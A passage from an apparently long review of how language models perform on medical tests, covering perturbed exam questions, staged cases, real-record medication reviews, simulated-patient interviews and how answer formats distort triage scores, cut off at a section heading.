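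Shuffling the answer options is a gentler test because it leaves the medical content unchanged. In the same study, it had no detectable effect on three of the models, and GPT-5.5 went from 94% to 98%. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), shuffling cut the MedQA score of GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, from 76.5% to 32.0%, not much better than guessing. Its scores on two other medical question sets fell by 27 and 45 points. These drops are so steep that another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on them, but if they hold up, this kind of brittleness has largely disappeared from the leading models.

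The unaltered exam no longer separates strong models. In April, the top ten models on Vals AI's *MedQA leaderboard* (2026), since archived, were within one point of each other, at about 96%. o1, a model from 2024, ranked first. These results all predate the models released in the autumn of 2026, so the newest systems' scores on altered questions are still unknown.

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) found more serious problems with questions that pair a short case with a medical image. They took 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image, and removed the image. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 37–38% right, when guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o got only 3.4%, mainly because it often refused to answer, so it had the lowest score even though refusing was sensible.

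When the image was missing, shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-5's score by another 5.7 points, Gemini's by 4.0 and o3's by 6.3. With the image present, shuffling did not lower scores, and GPT-5's rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. Shuffling seems to have reduced accuracy only when the models were already guessing.

Gu and colleagues' best evidence for brittleness comes from 40 questions in which they replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. The models still had all the information they needed to answer, but GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80.8% to 47.5%. o4-mini dropped by 34.2 points and o3 by a similar amount, while GPT-4o barely changed. Reasoning models had no advantage here. Gu and colleagues admit that the new images may have been harder to read than the originals, which would account for some of the drop. The result also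 has limited relevance to the Oxford trial, whose conversations contained no images.

### How much should a new fact matter?

Two of the objections to Bedi's experiment don't apply to script concordance tests, because medical schools have used the format for decades and doctors have taken the tests too. The examiner presents a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, adds one new fact, and asks how much that fact should raise or lower the examinee's confidence. Examinees score points for agreeing with a panel of experts.

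McCoy and colleagues compiled 750 of these questions and compared language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered four models, and the 2025 journal version covered ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, gives these scores from the later version:

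| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Specialists don't get close to 100% on this kind of test either, so the models' scores are better than they look. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009) gave a similar test to 155 people, and the specialists averaged 77, the residents 71 and the students 52. The questions were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but o3 may be closer to ten points behind a specialist than thirty.

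DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest drop in Bedi's test and GPT-4o one of the largest, yet DeepSeek-R1 scored eight points below GPT-4o in McCoy's test. So a model can be robust to one kind of change and weak at another. McCoy and colleagues found that the reasoning models chose the extremes of the scale too often and changed their assessments when a new fact should have made no difference. Two conversations in the Oxford trial went wrong in a similar way, when a model focused on an incidental detail.

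### Cases revealed in stages

A vignette normally gives the model all the information at once. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and presented each case in stages. The models answered questions about the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. They received the next batch of information even if they had done badly on the last question. Medical students marked the answers.

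*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. In the release, Rao says the models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case". Since patients always start there, this looks like strong evidence for brittleness.

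However, much of the contrast comes from the marking. A model got full credit only if it named every correct option and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has eight options and a model judges each of them correctly 82% of the time. If those judgements are independent, the model fails about 80% of such questions under this rule (1 − 0.82^8). The rule is much easier to satisfy for a final diagnosis, which has fewer correct answers.

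The study's own summary score suggests that the differentials were better than the failure rate implies. Rao and colleagues plot a model's accuracy in five areas as the corners of a pentagon, and divide the area of that shape by the area for a perfect model. If the five accuracies, in order around the pentagon, are *a* to *e*, the score is:

**(ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5**

Grok 4 scored 0.78. Even with perfect accuracy in the other four areas, it would have needed at least 45% on differentials to reach that score, because (2 × 0.45 + 3) / 5 = 0.78. If the press release is right that fewer than 20% of its differentials were fully correct, the accuracy figures probably include partial credit. In the researchers' regression, accuracy was about 21 points lower on differentials than on final diagnoses. This is still a weakness, but the difference is much smaller than the gap of more than 70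 points between the two failure rates.

The Oxford trial used almost the opposite rule, requiring only one match, and GPT-4o, which was also one of Rao's 21 models, scored 94.7% working alone. The cases differed, but the marking rules alone could explain much of the gap between the two results.

Rao and colleagues argue that models settle on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't confirm this, because a model that lists too many conditions fails in the same way as one that lists too few. Reasoning models did somewhat better, averaging 0.76 on the summary score against 0.67 for the rest. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so they may have underestimated some of the newer models. They also didn't ask any doctors to work through the cases.

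A comparison with doctors on real emergency patients gave a more favourable result. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) compared a model with two attending physicians at successive points in the same hospital visits. At triage, when the least information was available, the model scored 67% and the doctors 50–55%. By admission, the difference was no longer statistically significant. These figures come from allenlimd's critique of the study, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, which praises this experiment but objects that the study's other five experiments compared the model with doctors who had worked on different cases. Brodeur and colleagues don't think AI is ready to practise alone, according to TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work*.

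Doctors also find the start of a case hard, so a low score there doesn't by itself show that a model is brittle. But the emergency staff had already recorded what they thought was important. A chatbot talking to a patient at home has to get that information itself.

### Medication reviews from real records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* provides the most detailed evidence on how models go wrong with real patients. The researchers gave coded health records from Cheshire and Merseyside to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and asked it to find problems with each patient's medicines and propose a fix. A clinician judged its output for 277 patients.

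The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 who didn't. But it identified all of the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully correct fix for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 it correctly cleared, it got 130 of the 277 patients (47%) completely right. The Oxford models, tested without users, were also much better at naming conditions than at deciding what to do.

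The researchers sorted its 178 failures into five categories:

| Category | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the facts are uncertain | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of a drug interaction, without asking a specialist about the risk of relapse |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
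| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of the same tablet as an accidental duplicate |
| Factual error | 25 | Mistaking a brand of angina drug for an opioid |
| Choosing an unsafe route to a sensible goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once when the patient needed to taper off it |

The researchers class every category except factual error as a failure to reason about context. In the duplicate-tablet case, for example, a 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for ramipril, a blood pressure drug, in strengths of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. She was supposed to take both because her intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model recommended stopping the smaller one, which would have cut her dose by a third.

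The researchers attribute mistakes like this to British prescribing conventions that rarely appear in training material. But they had told the model in its instructions that duplicate prescriptions are a common way to reach a dose that isn't available in a single prescription, and it still didn't apply this convention to the patient. The error is therefore hard to attribute to missing knowledge, and no user was involved who could have caused it.

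Other failures are harder to attribute to the model. In 42 of the 51 cases of overconfidence, it acted without gathering information it needed, and in 12 of the 23 cases involving an unsafe route, it should also have gathered more information first. Together these cases make up 30% of all the failures. But the model had nobody to ask. It produced its answer in one pass, from records without doctors' free-text notes. The researchers had also told it to be decisive and not to offer a specialist referral alone as an intervention, although in the methotrexate case the clinician wanted it to seek specialist advice. So even with no user present, part of what looks like poor reasoning may be a problem of elicitation.

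Performance declined substantially but gradually as cases became more complicated. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model averaged 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for those taking fifteen or more. This is not brittleness in Woods's sense, which requires a sudden fall.

The model was also inconsistent. The researchers ran it ten times on each record and scored the results automatically. The gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55 on a scale of 0 to 1. If identical records can produce such different reviews, differences in wording may not explain why GPT-4o gave opposite advice in response to two similar headache messages in the Oxford trial.

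The 47% figure is not the model's success rate for ordinary patients, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult cases. But their only clinician could see the model's answers while judging them, which probably made the marks more generous. The clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it. No other doctor independently reviewed the same records, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes a busy GP would also have made.

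### Newer models on real cases

It is often fair to object that findings like these come from outdated models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 the average medical study was evaluating a model about 18 months old. But tests without human participants are quick to repeat, and several from 2026 used fairly recent models.

In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, ChatGPT-5.2 matched the reference diagnosis for 65.0% of 120 lung patients, Microsoft Copilot for 63.3% and Gemini 3 Flash for 48.3%. The physicians' own primary diagnosis matched it for 90.8% of the same patients. However, the physicians had presumably met the patients, while the models worked from structured data and chest X-rays, so part of the physicians' advantage may come from what they saw or asked about in the room.

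Models also scored low on two benchmarks built from real clinical text. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models can score around 92 on medical exams but reached 44.8% on BRIDGE, a set of tasks drawn from health records, case reports and consultations. *LiveMedBench* tested 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities, and the best, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%.

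The gap between 92% and 45% is not a drop in Bedi's sense, because the tasks behind the lower score are different and may be harder. A program marked each answer against a checklist drawn from a doctor's reply, and a model lost points for leaving out anything the doctor had mentioned. GPT-5.2's score of 39.2% therefore doesn't mean that it was wrong in most cases.

In a more telling comparison, *LiveMedBench* found that 84% of the models did worse on cases posted after their training data ended than on earlier ones. Some models' training data probably included the earlier cases or very similar ones. If so, ordinary benchmark scores overstate how well models handle a new patient, even when the text is complete and tidy. Changes in medical knowledge could also explain some of the decline, since a model's training data can't include guidelines published later.

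### From these tests to lay users

There is good evidence that language models apply medical knowledge less reliably than their exam scores suggest. The best recent models have improved a lot on altered questions, but they still sometimes commit to an answer when they should hold back. It is much harder to say how far this explains the gap in the Oxford trial, because none of these tests changed the input the way a patient does. Bedi and colleagues altered the answer options but not the description of the patient. The NHS model read coded records, and Rao's models read cases written in a doctor's prose.

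The losses measured in these tests transfer poorly to conversations with users, as results for GPT-4o show, since it was tested in both Bedi's study and the Oxford trial. If untidy wording had cut its 94.7% by the same 36.8 points as "None of the other answers" did, it would have named a relevant condition in about 58% of conversations, even with every fact supplied. It actually did so in 65.7%, although some users left out important facts. Bedi's result therefore predicts too large a loss for this model, while the shuffling tests on newer models would predict almost none. Brittleness could account for anywhere from none to all of the 29 points that GPT-4o lost before naming a condition, and these tests don't narrow that range.

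They also have nothing to measure after that point, where more than half of the Oxford trial's fall in accuracy occurred.

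## Missing facts and simulated patients: whether models ask for what they need

When a patient leaves out an important symptom, a doctor can ask about it. To test whether language models do the same, researchers give a model only part of a case and give the rest to a simulated patient, played by a second language model as in the Oxford team's simulations. The first model asks questions and then makes a diagnosis, and the researchers compare its score with its score when it reads the whole case.

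Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, illustrate the design with the case of a 55-year-old man who has been in intensive care. He has had fevers after bowel surgery, is tightly wrapped in blankets, and has suddenly developed blisters on his trunk and arms. The diagnosis is miliaria crystallina, small blisters that form when sweat can't escape, so the fevers and blankets are important clues. But the simulated patient first mentions only the sudden rash. The model asks about his age, how long he has had the rash, and any new substances or medicines. These questions are reasonable but unlikely to bring up the blankets, which few patients would think to mention.

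The result in this design depends on elicitation and on how well the model uses the facts it gets. Boredom and distrust of the chatbot can't affect it, and neither can uptake, because the researchers mark the model's own diagnosis.

### The same patients with less and more information

The simplest version has no conversation. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 160 people who went to a Beijing hospital with low back pain, 20 for each of eight causes. The models first received only the chief complaint, a brief statement of why the patient came. They then received a 33-item questionnaire covering symptoms, medical history and some findings from a physical examination. "Triage" here means deciding whether the problem is musculoskeletal and, if it isn't, choosing the right department.

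| Task | Model | Chief complaint | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (160 patients) | DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Triage (160 patients) | ChatGPT 5.1 | 75.6% | 93.1% |
| Diagnosis (120 musculoskeletal patients) | DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.3% | 76.7% |
| Diagnosis (120 musculoskeletal patients) | ChatGPT 5.1 | 35.0% | 87.5% |

DeepSeek's improvement in triage was not statistically significant. The triage scores are also less informative than the diagnosis scores, because 120 of the 160 patients had a musculoskeletal problem and a model that always gave that answer would score 75%. ChatGPT's diagnosis score rose by more than 50 points, and its score on spinal fractures caused by osteoporosis rose from 10% to 100%.

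Missing facts can therefore cause a loss at least as large as the 26 points that the Oxford models lost before naming a condition. Surgeons had translated and standardised all the text, so awkward wording can't explain the loss in this study. But the models received the extra facts without asking for them, and some, such as the result of a straight-leg-raise test, would be hard to get from a patient at home.

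DeepSeek was better than ChatGPT at diagnosis when the models had only the complaint, but ChatGPT was better when they had the questionnaire. Someone who chose between them using complete cases would pick the worse model for patients who say very little.

More information didn't always help. Triage of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, stayed poor, at 55% accuracy for DeepSeek and 60% for ChatGPT, which Ma and colleagues attribute largely to the lack of blood tests and scans. For cancer that had spread to the spine, DeepSeek's triage accuracy fell from 100% with the complaint alone to 80% with the questionnaire. Ma and colleagues suggest that the extra details distracted the models, as seems to have happened in two of the Oxford conversations. But DeepSeek's diagnostic accuracy for these tumours rose from 25% to 55%. The initial 100% for triage probably came from treating back pain as musculoskeletal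 by default, so the fall is weak evidence of brittleness.

### Answering with half the message missing

A model has to notice that information is missing before it can ask for it. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question. The study counted how often four models instead answered confidently, as if nothing were missing.

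Claude Opus 4.8 did so 8% of the time, Grok 4.3 21%, GPT-5.5 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 33%. These figures come from language models that judged only other companies' models. When GPT-5.5 graded its own replies, its rate was 14%. The outside judges may have been too lenient. In a blinded sample of 50 replies, the four judges each approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%.

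The deletions were crude. Of 33 shortened prompts that the researcher checked, 14 were still answerable and seven were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where a confident reply may be fine. Claude still did best and Gemini worst on the prompts that had lost necessary medical facts. The test may also have been too easy, because 24 of the 33 prompts broke off mid-word, a strong hint of missing information that a model wouldn't get from a patient who forgets to mention diabetes.

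All four models scored between 92% and 96% on unaltered MedQA questions, so the researcher blames poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and the information it has, rather than a lack of knowledge. The spread from 8% to 33% among models with similar exam scores supports this. It also means developers can reduce the problem without teaching a model more medicine. However, a model could pass the test just by saying that it can't be sure, without finding out what it needs to know.

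### Interviews with a simulated patient

In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested how well models question patients. They turned 1,387 exam questions and published diagnostic cases into records with up to 24 types of clinical information. Three resident physicians checked the records. Each of 15 models got a short note from the patient's chart and up to 20 turns to interview a simulated patient, with instructions to ask focused follow-up questions. The patient answered only from the record and said when it didn't know. The model then gave a one-line diagnosis.

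Every model did much worse after an interview than when it had the full record. The falls ranged from 13 to 39 points. Six of the models show how little the result depended on the amount of information gathered:

| Model | Accuracy with full record | Accuracy after interview | Share of available facts elicited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.0% | 41.9% | 14.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 60.3% | 36.4% | 11.6% |
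| HuatuoGPT | 60.6% | 35.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 31.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 26.7% | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 24.7% | 30.0% |

GPT-4o lost 36 points, compared with 29 before it named a condition in the Oxford trial, though the cases and marking were different.

None of the 15 models elicited more than 37% of the available facts, although at least 90% of most models' questions were relevant. This seems to support interaction failure, though two other results weaken the case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 elicited about three times as many facts as GPT-4o but made fewer correct diagnoses, and longer interviews barely helped most models after 6 to 12 turns. The measure also counts every type of information equally, although one well-chosen fact may be more useful than ten routine ones. It may be too strict as well, because GPT-4o's 10% amounts to fewer than three types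 out of at most 24, from a conversation that averaged almost 14 turns.

Mohamed and colleagues then gave 60 difficult cases to three resident physicians and five of the models, all using the same simulated patient. The residents diagnosed 48% of cases correctly on average, and the models 27%. Even the lowest-scoring resident diagnosed more cases correctly than the best model, 27 compared with 19. The residents also needed fewer turns, 7.3 compared with 12.3 for the models.

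The residents probably asked better questions than the models, since they needed so few, but they never diagnosed the cases from the full records. They might have beaten the models there too, in which case part of their advantage lies in reasoning. The models in this comparison were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5 still lost 30 and 34 points in the main test, which had no doctors for comparison.

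### Why the interviews failed

The researchers read 943 failed interviews by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash and labelled the mistakes. An interview could have more than one label.

| Failure | Share of failed interviews | Which explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging despite sufficient evidence | 40% | Mostly brittleness: the facts had arrived, but the model didn't turn them into an answer |
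| Not asking the decisive questions | 30% | Interaction failure, caused by the model |
| Stopping at a broad label | 13% | Brittleness if the facts were there, though strict marking may add to it |
| No usable diagnosis | 9% | Neither: the model failed to complete the task |

The interaction explanation predicts that models will fail to ask for what they need, but this failure appears in less than a third of the failed interviews. Hedging, broad labels or both appear in 40% to 53%, depending on how much the two overlap. In those interviews, the model had some useful information and still failed. At least 8% of the failures fit none of the four categories.

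The hedging figure needs careful interpretation. A model that answered "it could be X or Y" failed here, whereas the Oxford trial accepted a list that included one correct condition. Someone reading a failed interview may also find the evidence sufficient because they already know the diagnosis. It is a little odd that GPT-4o supposedly had enough evidence in 35% of its failures when it elicited only a tenth of the available facts, though the chart note may have supplied some of the evidence.

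Models also got credit for caution when half the message was missing, but *MedRoundsQA* counts it as a mistake. Both rules are reasonable, because a doctor should hold back while important facts are missing and commit once they arrive. Simply training a model to hedge more would improve its score on the first test and probably lower it on the second.

Mohamed and colleagues also varied how the simulated patient talked while keeping the underlying record the same. Accuracy was about 7–8 points higher with the most educated patients than with the least educated. All 15 models lost more accuracy than that when they had to interview the patient instead of reading the full record, so communication style can't account for most of the drop.

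Even those 7–8 points reflect both the patient's wording and the questions the model asked in response. In one heart failure case, a patient with low health literacy talked about eating too much salt, and the model settled on a vague stomach complaint. A more articulate version of the same patient mentioned rapid weight gain and swelling. The model then asked about breathlessness when lying flat, a typical sign of heart failure, and got the diagnosis right. The model's brittleness to wording changed which questions it asked, and so which facts it got from the patient.

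### Facts never gathered and facts not put together

A model can fail an interview because it never learns the important facts, or because it learns them piecemeal and doesn't combine them. Johri and colleagues separated these causes in the experiment that established the medical version of this finding. They turned 2,000 written cases into conversations with a simulated patient, then had a model rewrite each conversation into one paragraph containing only what the patient had revealed. If scattered facts were the main problem, the summary should restore most of the lost accuracy.

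| What GPT-4 received | With four answer options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Summary of the conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Conversation with follow-up questions | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

The summary recovered only about 4 of the 19 points lost with answer options, and less than 1 of the 22 lost without them. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from facts that never came up in the conversation. GPT-4's questions doubled its score without options, but closed little more than a third of the gap between its scores on the opening description and on the full case.

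GPT-4's failures don't account for all of the remainder. Exam cases often include examination findings and test results, but GPT-4 was told to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history. The patient also spoke in everyday language, and summarising the conversation can't restore precision missing from the patient's answers. Still, this is the clearest evidence from simulated patients that missing facts do more damage than the conversational format. *MedRoundsQA* seems to point the other way, because it found hedging more common than failing to ask. But its labels cover only failed interviews and rely on reviewers' judgement, whereas Johri and colleagues measured the difference directly, though on an older model.

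Outside medicine, spreading information over several messages can by itself make models perform much worse. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split instructions for tasks such as coding and arithmetic into pieces and had a simulated user reveal no more than one per message. Although the user could supply everything in the original instruction by the end, the 15 models performed 39% worse on average than when they got it all at once. They guessed at missing details, offered a full solution too early and then kept to it. Their best attempts were only slightly worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew considerably.

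The effect may have been smaller in Johri's experiment because a doctor can often make a diagnosis without every detail, whereas a program usually fails if it violates one requirement. GPT-4 also had instructions to keep asking questions until it was confident, while Laban and colleagues gave their models no advice about handling the conversation. Premature answers would matter more in an ordinary chatbot, which often replies to the first message with a full explanation.

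Newer models have only partly overcome this. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, although some lost only 10–20% on Python programming. In medicine, *MedPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) ran 7,097 conversations between simulated patients and nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and all nine did poorly on differential diagnosis. But the study didn't compare these results with performance on complete cases, and Rao's models had trouble with differentials even without interviewing anyone.

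A training experiment gives better evidence about whether models have the underlying ability. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) first taught five small models to wait or ask when details were missing. They then trained each model to answer at the end of a conversation as it would if given the same facts in one message. The models learned from their own answers, without solutions from a stronger model. On school mathematics problems, they started at least 31% below their single-message performance and reached 92–100% of it after training.

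Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap is "behavioral rather than capability-bound", which seems right for mathematics. This supports the view that a model can be competent and still fail to show it in conversation, but it also shows that the fix may lie in the model instead of the user. It is unclear whether the same training would work for diagnosis, because the model would have to work out which of hundreds of possible questions to ask. In these mathematics problems, the simulated user eventually provides every fact anyway.

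### What simulated patients leave out

Simulated patients make experiments fair because every model and doctor can question the same patient. When Mohamed and colleagues varied the language model playing the patient, GPT-4o's accuracy as the doctor changed by no more than two points. But those patients all followed the same rules, so they could all be unrealistic in the same ways.

*VeriSim* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI with less cooperative patients, calls one such habit the "Idealized Patient" assumption, in which the patient gives an accurate, coherent and complete history as soon as the model asks. Doing well with such a patient shows that a model can choose a question, but not that it can get a usable answer from a real patient.

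In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. They then built a simulator with separate controls for clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style. Fifteen people who tried to tell its conversations from real ones were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

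When five types of simulated patient consulted four models, the patient's communication style could significantly change how urgent the models rated the case. A benchmark with one articulate patient would miss this effect. Because the simulator handles style separately from clinical content, this is some of the more direct evidence for brittleness, unless style also affected which facts came up in the conversation, as it did in the heart failure case.

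A simulated patient may sound convincing but leave out different facts than a real patient would. A reviewer checking for realism can notice stilted phrasing, but can't see what a real patient knew and didn't mention. People may also say less because they are talking to a machine. Developments Today's *AI Triage Has a Human Bottleneck* describes an experiment in which 500 participants wrote reports of headaches or flu-like symptoms. Those who thought an AI would read the report gave less detail, and their reports were less useful for judging urgency. Simulated patients won't hold back detail in this way unless they are designed to.

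These omissions suggest that simulations understate how much information goes missing with real users, and Laban and colleagues think this is true of their own results. But medical benchmarks may also overstate it. Their cases are often harder than the common conditions in the Oxford trial, where simulated users did much better than real people. A simulated patient who waits for each question may also volunteer less than a person would. In most of the Oxford transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the model eventually received all the relevant details, although the participants had a script to work from. The models in *MedRoundsQA* extracted at most 37% of the facts in the record.

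## Triage tests and the effect of the answer format

The Oxford models often chose the wrong level of care even when no users were involved, and the fixed answer options may partly explain this. Evidence on the effect of answer format comes from a dispute over ChatGPT Health, in which a second team reran the disputed cases and changed how models had to answer.

### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026, days after its launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings or laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race or gender, added an obstacle to getting care, or added a remark from family or friends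 playing down the symptoms.

Every message told ChatGPT Health to use only the information it contained and to reply with a short explanation, a confidence rating and one letter:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: get an appointment within a few weeks
- C: be seen within one to two days
- D: leave for the emergency room immediately

ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even when it would normally have asked a question. Three doctors set the correct answers using clinical guidelines, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

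In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health chose C when the answer was D. The 64 responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency room in all 128 responses. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general. A journal referee also objected, in the *Peer Review File* (2026), that the variants affected the answers so little that the researchers hadn't really tested the product 960 times.

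The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the patient also had low oxygen and slightly raised carbon dioxide, which Ramaswamy and colleagues interpret as a sign of impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health typically replied that the patient could still speak in full sentences and needed prompt assessment, and then chose C.

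### Letters and free text on another asthma case

In March 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued that the exam-style instructions had caused much of the failure. They gave five models 17 scenarios written as patients' messages. For the same messages, the models chose the right urgency 63.6% of the time with instructions like those in the original study and 70.1% of the time without them.

The researchers then took a single asthma case and changed only the form of the answer, running each model 25 times per format:

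| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in free text | Change across all 17 scenarios without exam instructions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | +4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | +3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | −0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | +14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | +10.6 |

Three of the models consistently advised emergency care for asthma, but their scores looked dangerous when they had to answer with a letter. This can't be the main reason scores improved by 6.4 points overall. The Claude models improved most across the 17 scenarios, although the letter made no difference to their asthma results, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's asthma results were the most affected by the letter and it didn't improve overall. The researchers had removed the models' general background instructions along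 with the exam-style ones, so either change could have helped.

Requiring a letter answer did not always cause failure on the asthma case. In a smaller test with this requirement, the five models were right in 10 of 25 runs when the case was in the structured format, 12 of 25 when it was a realistic patient message, and all 25 when it was a pared-down patient message.

### How a letter can misreport advice

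Suppose a model advises an asthma patient to be seen today, within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency room. None of the four letters fits this advice, because C allows a wait of up to two days and D means going to the emergency room now. If the model has to choose, it may pick C. The test then records a missed emergency, even though a patient who read the full advice would have been seen that day.

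When the model answers freely, whoever marks the answer has to choose the letter instead. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models as judges to convert each free-text reply into a letter, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore contingency advice. For a patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the replies typically recommended checking glucose and ketones, being seen that day, and going to the emergency room if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judges often scored this as C, although a patient without a meter who followed the advice would go straight to the emergency room.

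Conditional advice like this was common. By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text replies made their advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. The original test prohibited questions, and the free-text version ended before the patient could answer them.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a related paper with Fraile Navarro as first author, looked inside small open models for the cause. Activity patterns associated with medical content appeared while the models read the case, whatever the answer format, but were inactive when a model chose a letter. In the smallest model, shuffling which letter stood for which option brought accuracy back to the free-text level, so a bias toward particular letters probably caused much of that model's loss of accuracy. Two larger models did better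 with multiple choice than with free text.

### The original cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues used scenarios that language models wrote under a doctor's direction, and some were easier than the originals. Their ketoacidosis patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, while the original patient had mild nausea and could still drink. Unsurprisingly, all five models recognised the emergency every time.

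Their second study avoids this problem. They rewrote the 60 original vignettes as patients' messages without changing the facts, and had a doctor check the rewrites. Six models then answered both versions, with a letter and in free text.

| Wording | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
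| Patient's message | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, the models did worse in free text, especially on the emergencies. The researchers withdrew their general claim that natural conversation improves triage, and changed "not model capability" in the paper's title to "not only model capability".

Across all 60 vignettes, the answer format changed accuracy by less than six points, and the models were still wrong about 16% of the time in the best format. The format had a much larger effect on the four emergency vignettes, where all the free-text errors were recommendations that the judges scored as C. A test with so few emergencies can therefore produce a reassuring or an alarming figure for the same models.

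Scoring may not explain the whole difference, however. When the models had to answer with a letter for the patient with only symptoms of ketoacidosis, they all chose the emergency room in every run. In free text, they often suggested checking ketones first. A patient given the first answer would leave for hospital immediately, while one given the second might spend an hour looking for a ketone meter.

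The answer key is also open to question. The doctor who audited a sample of the free-text replies didn't agree that the asthma case was clearly an emergency, and rated 20 of 23 replies as safe. If that doctor is right, most of the original 33 errors were not errors. But the audit is one person's opinion of a small, deliberately difficult sample, while the three doctors who set the original answers agreed closely and worked from published guidelines. The key therefore deserves more weight than the audit, at least for the version with worrying test results.

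### Failures that remain when the format is fixed

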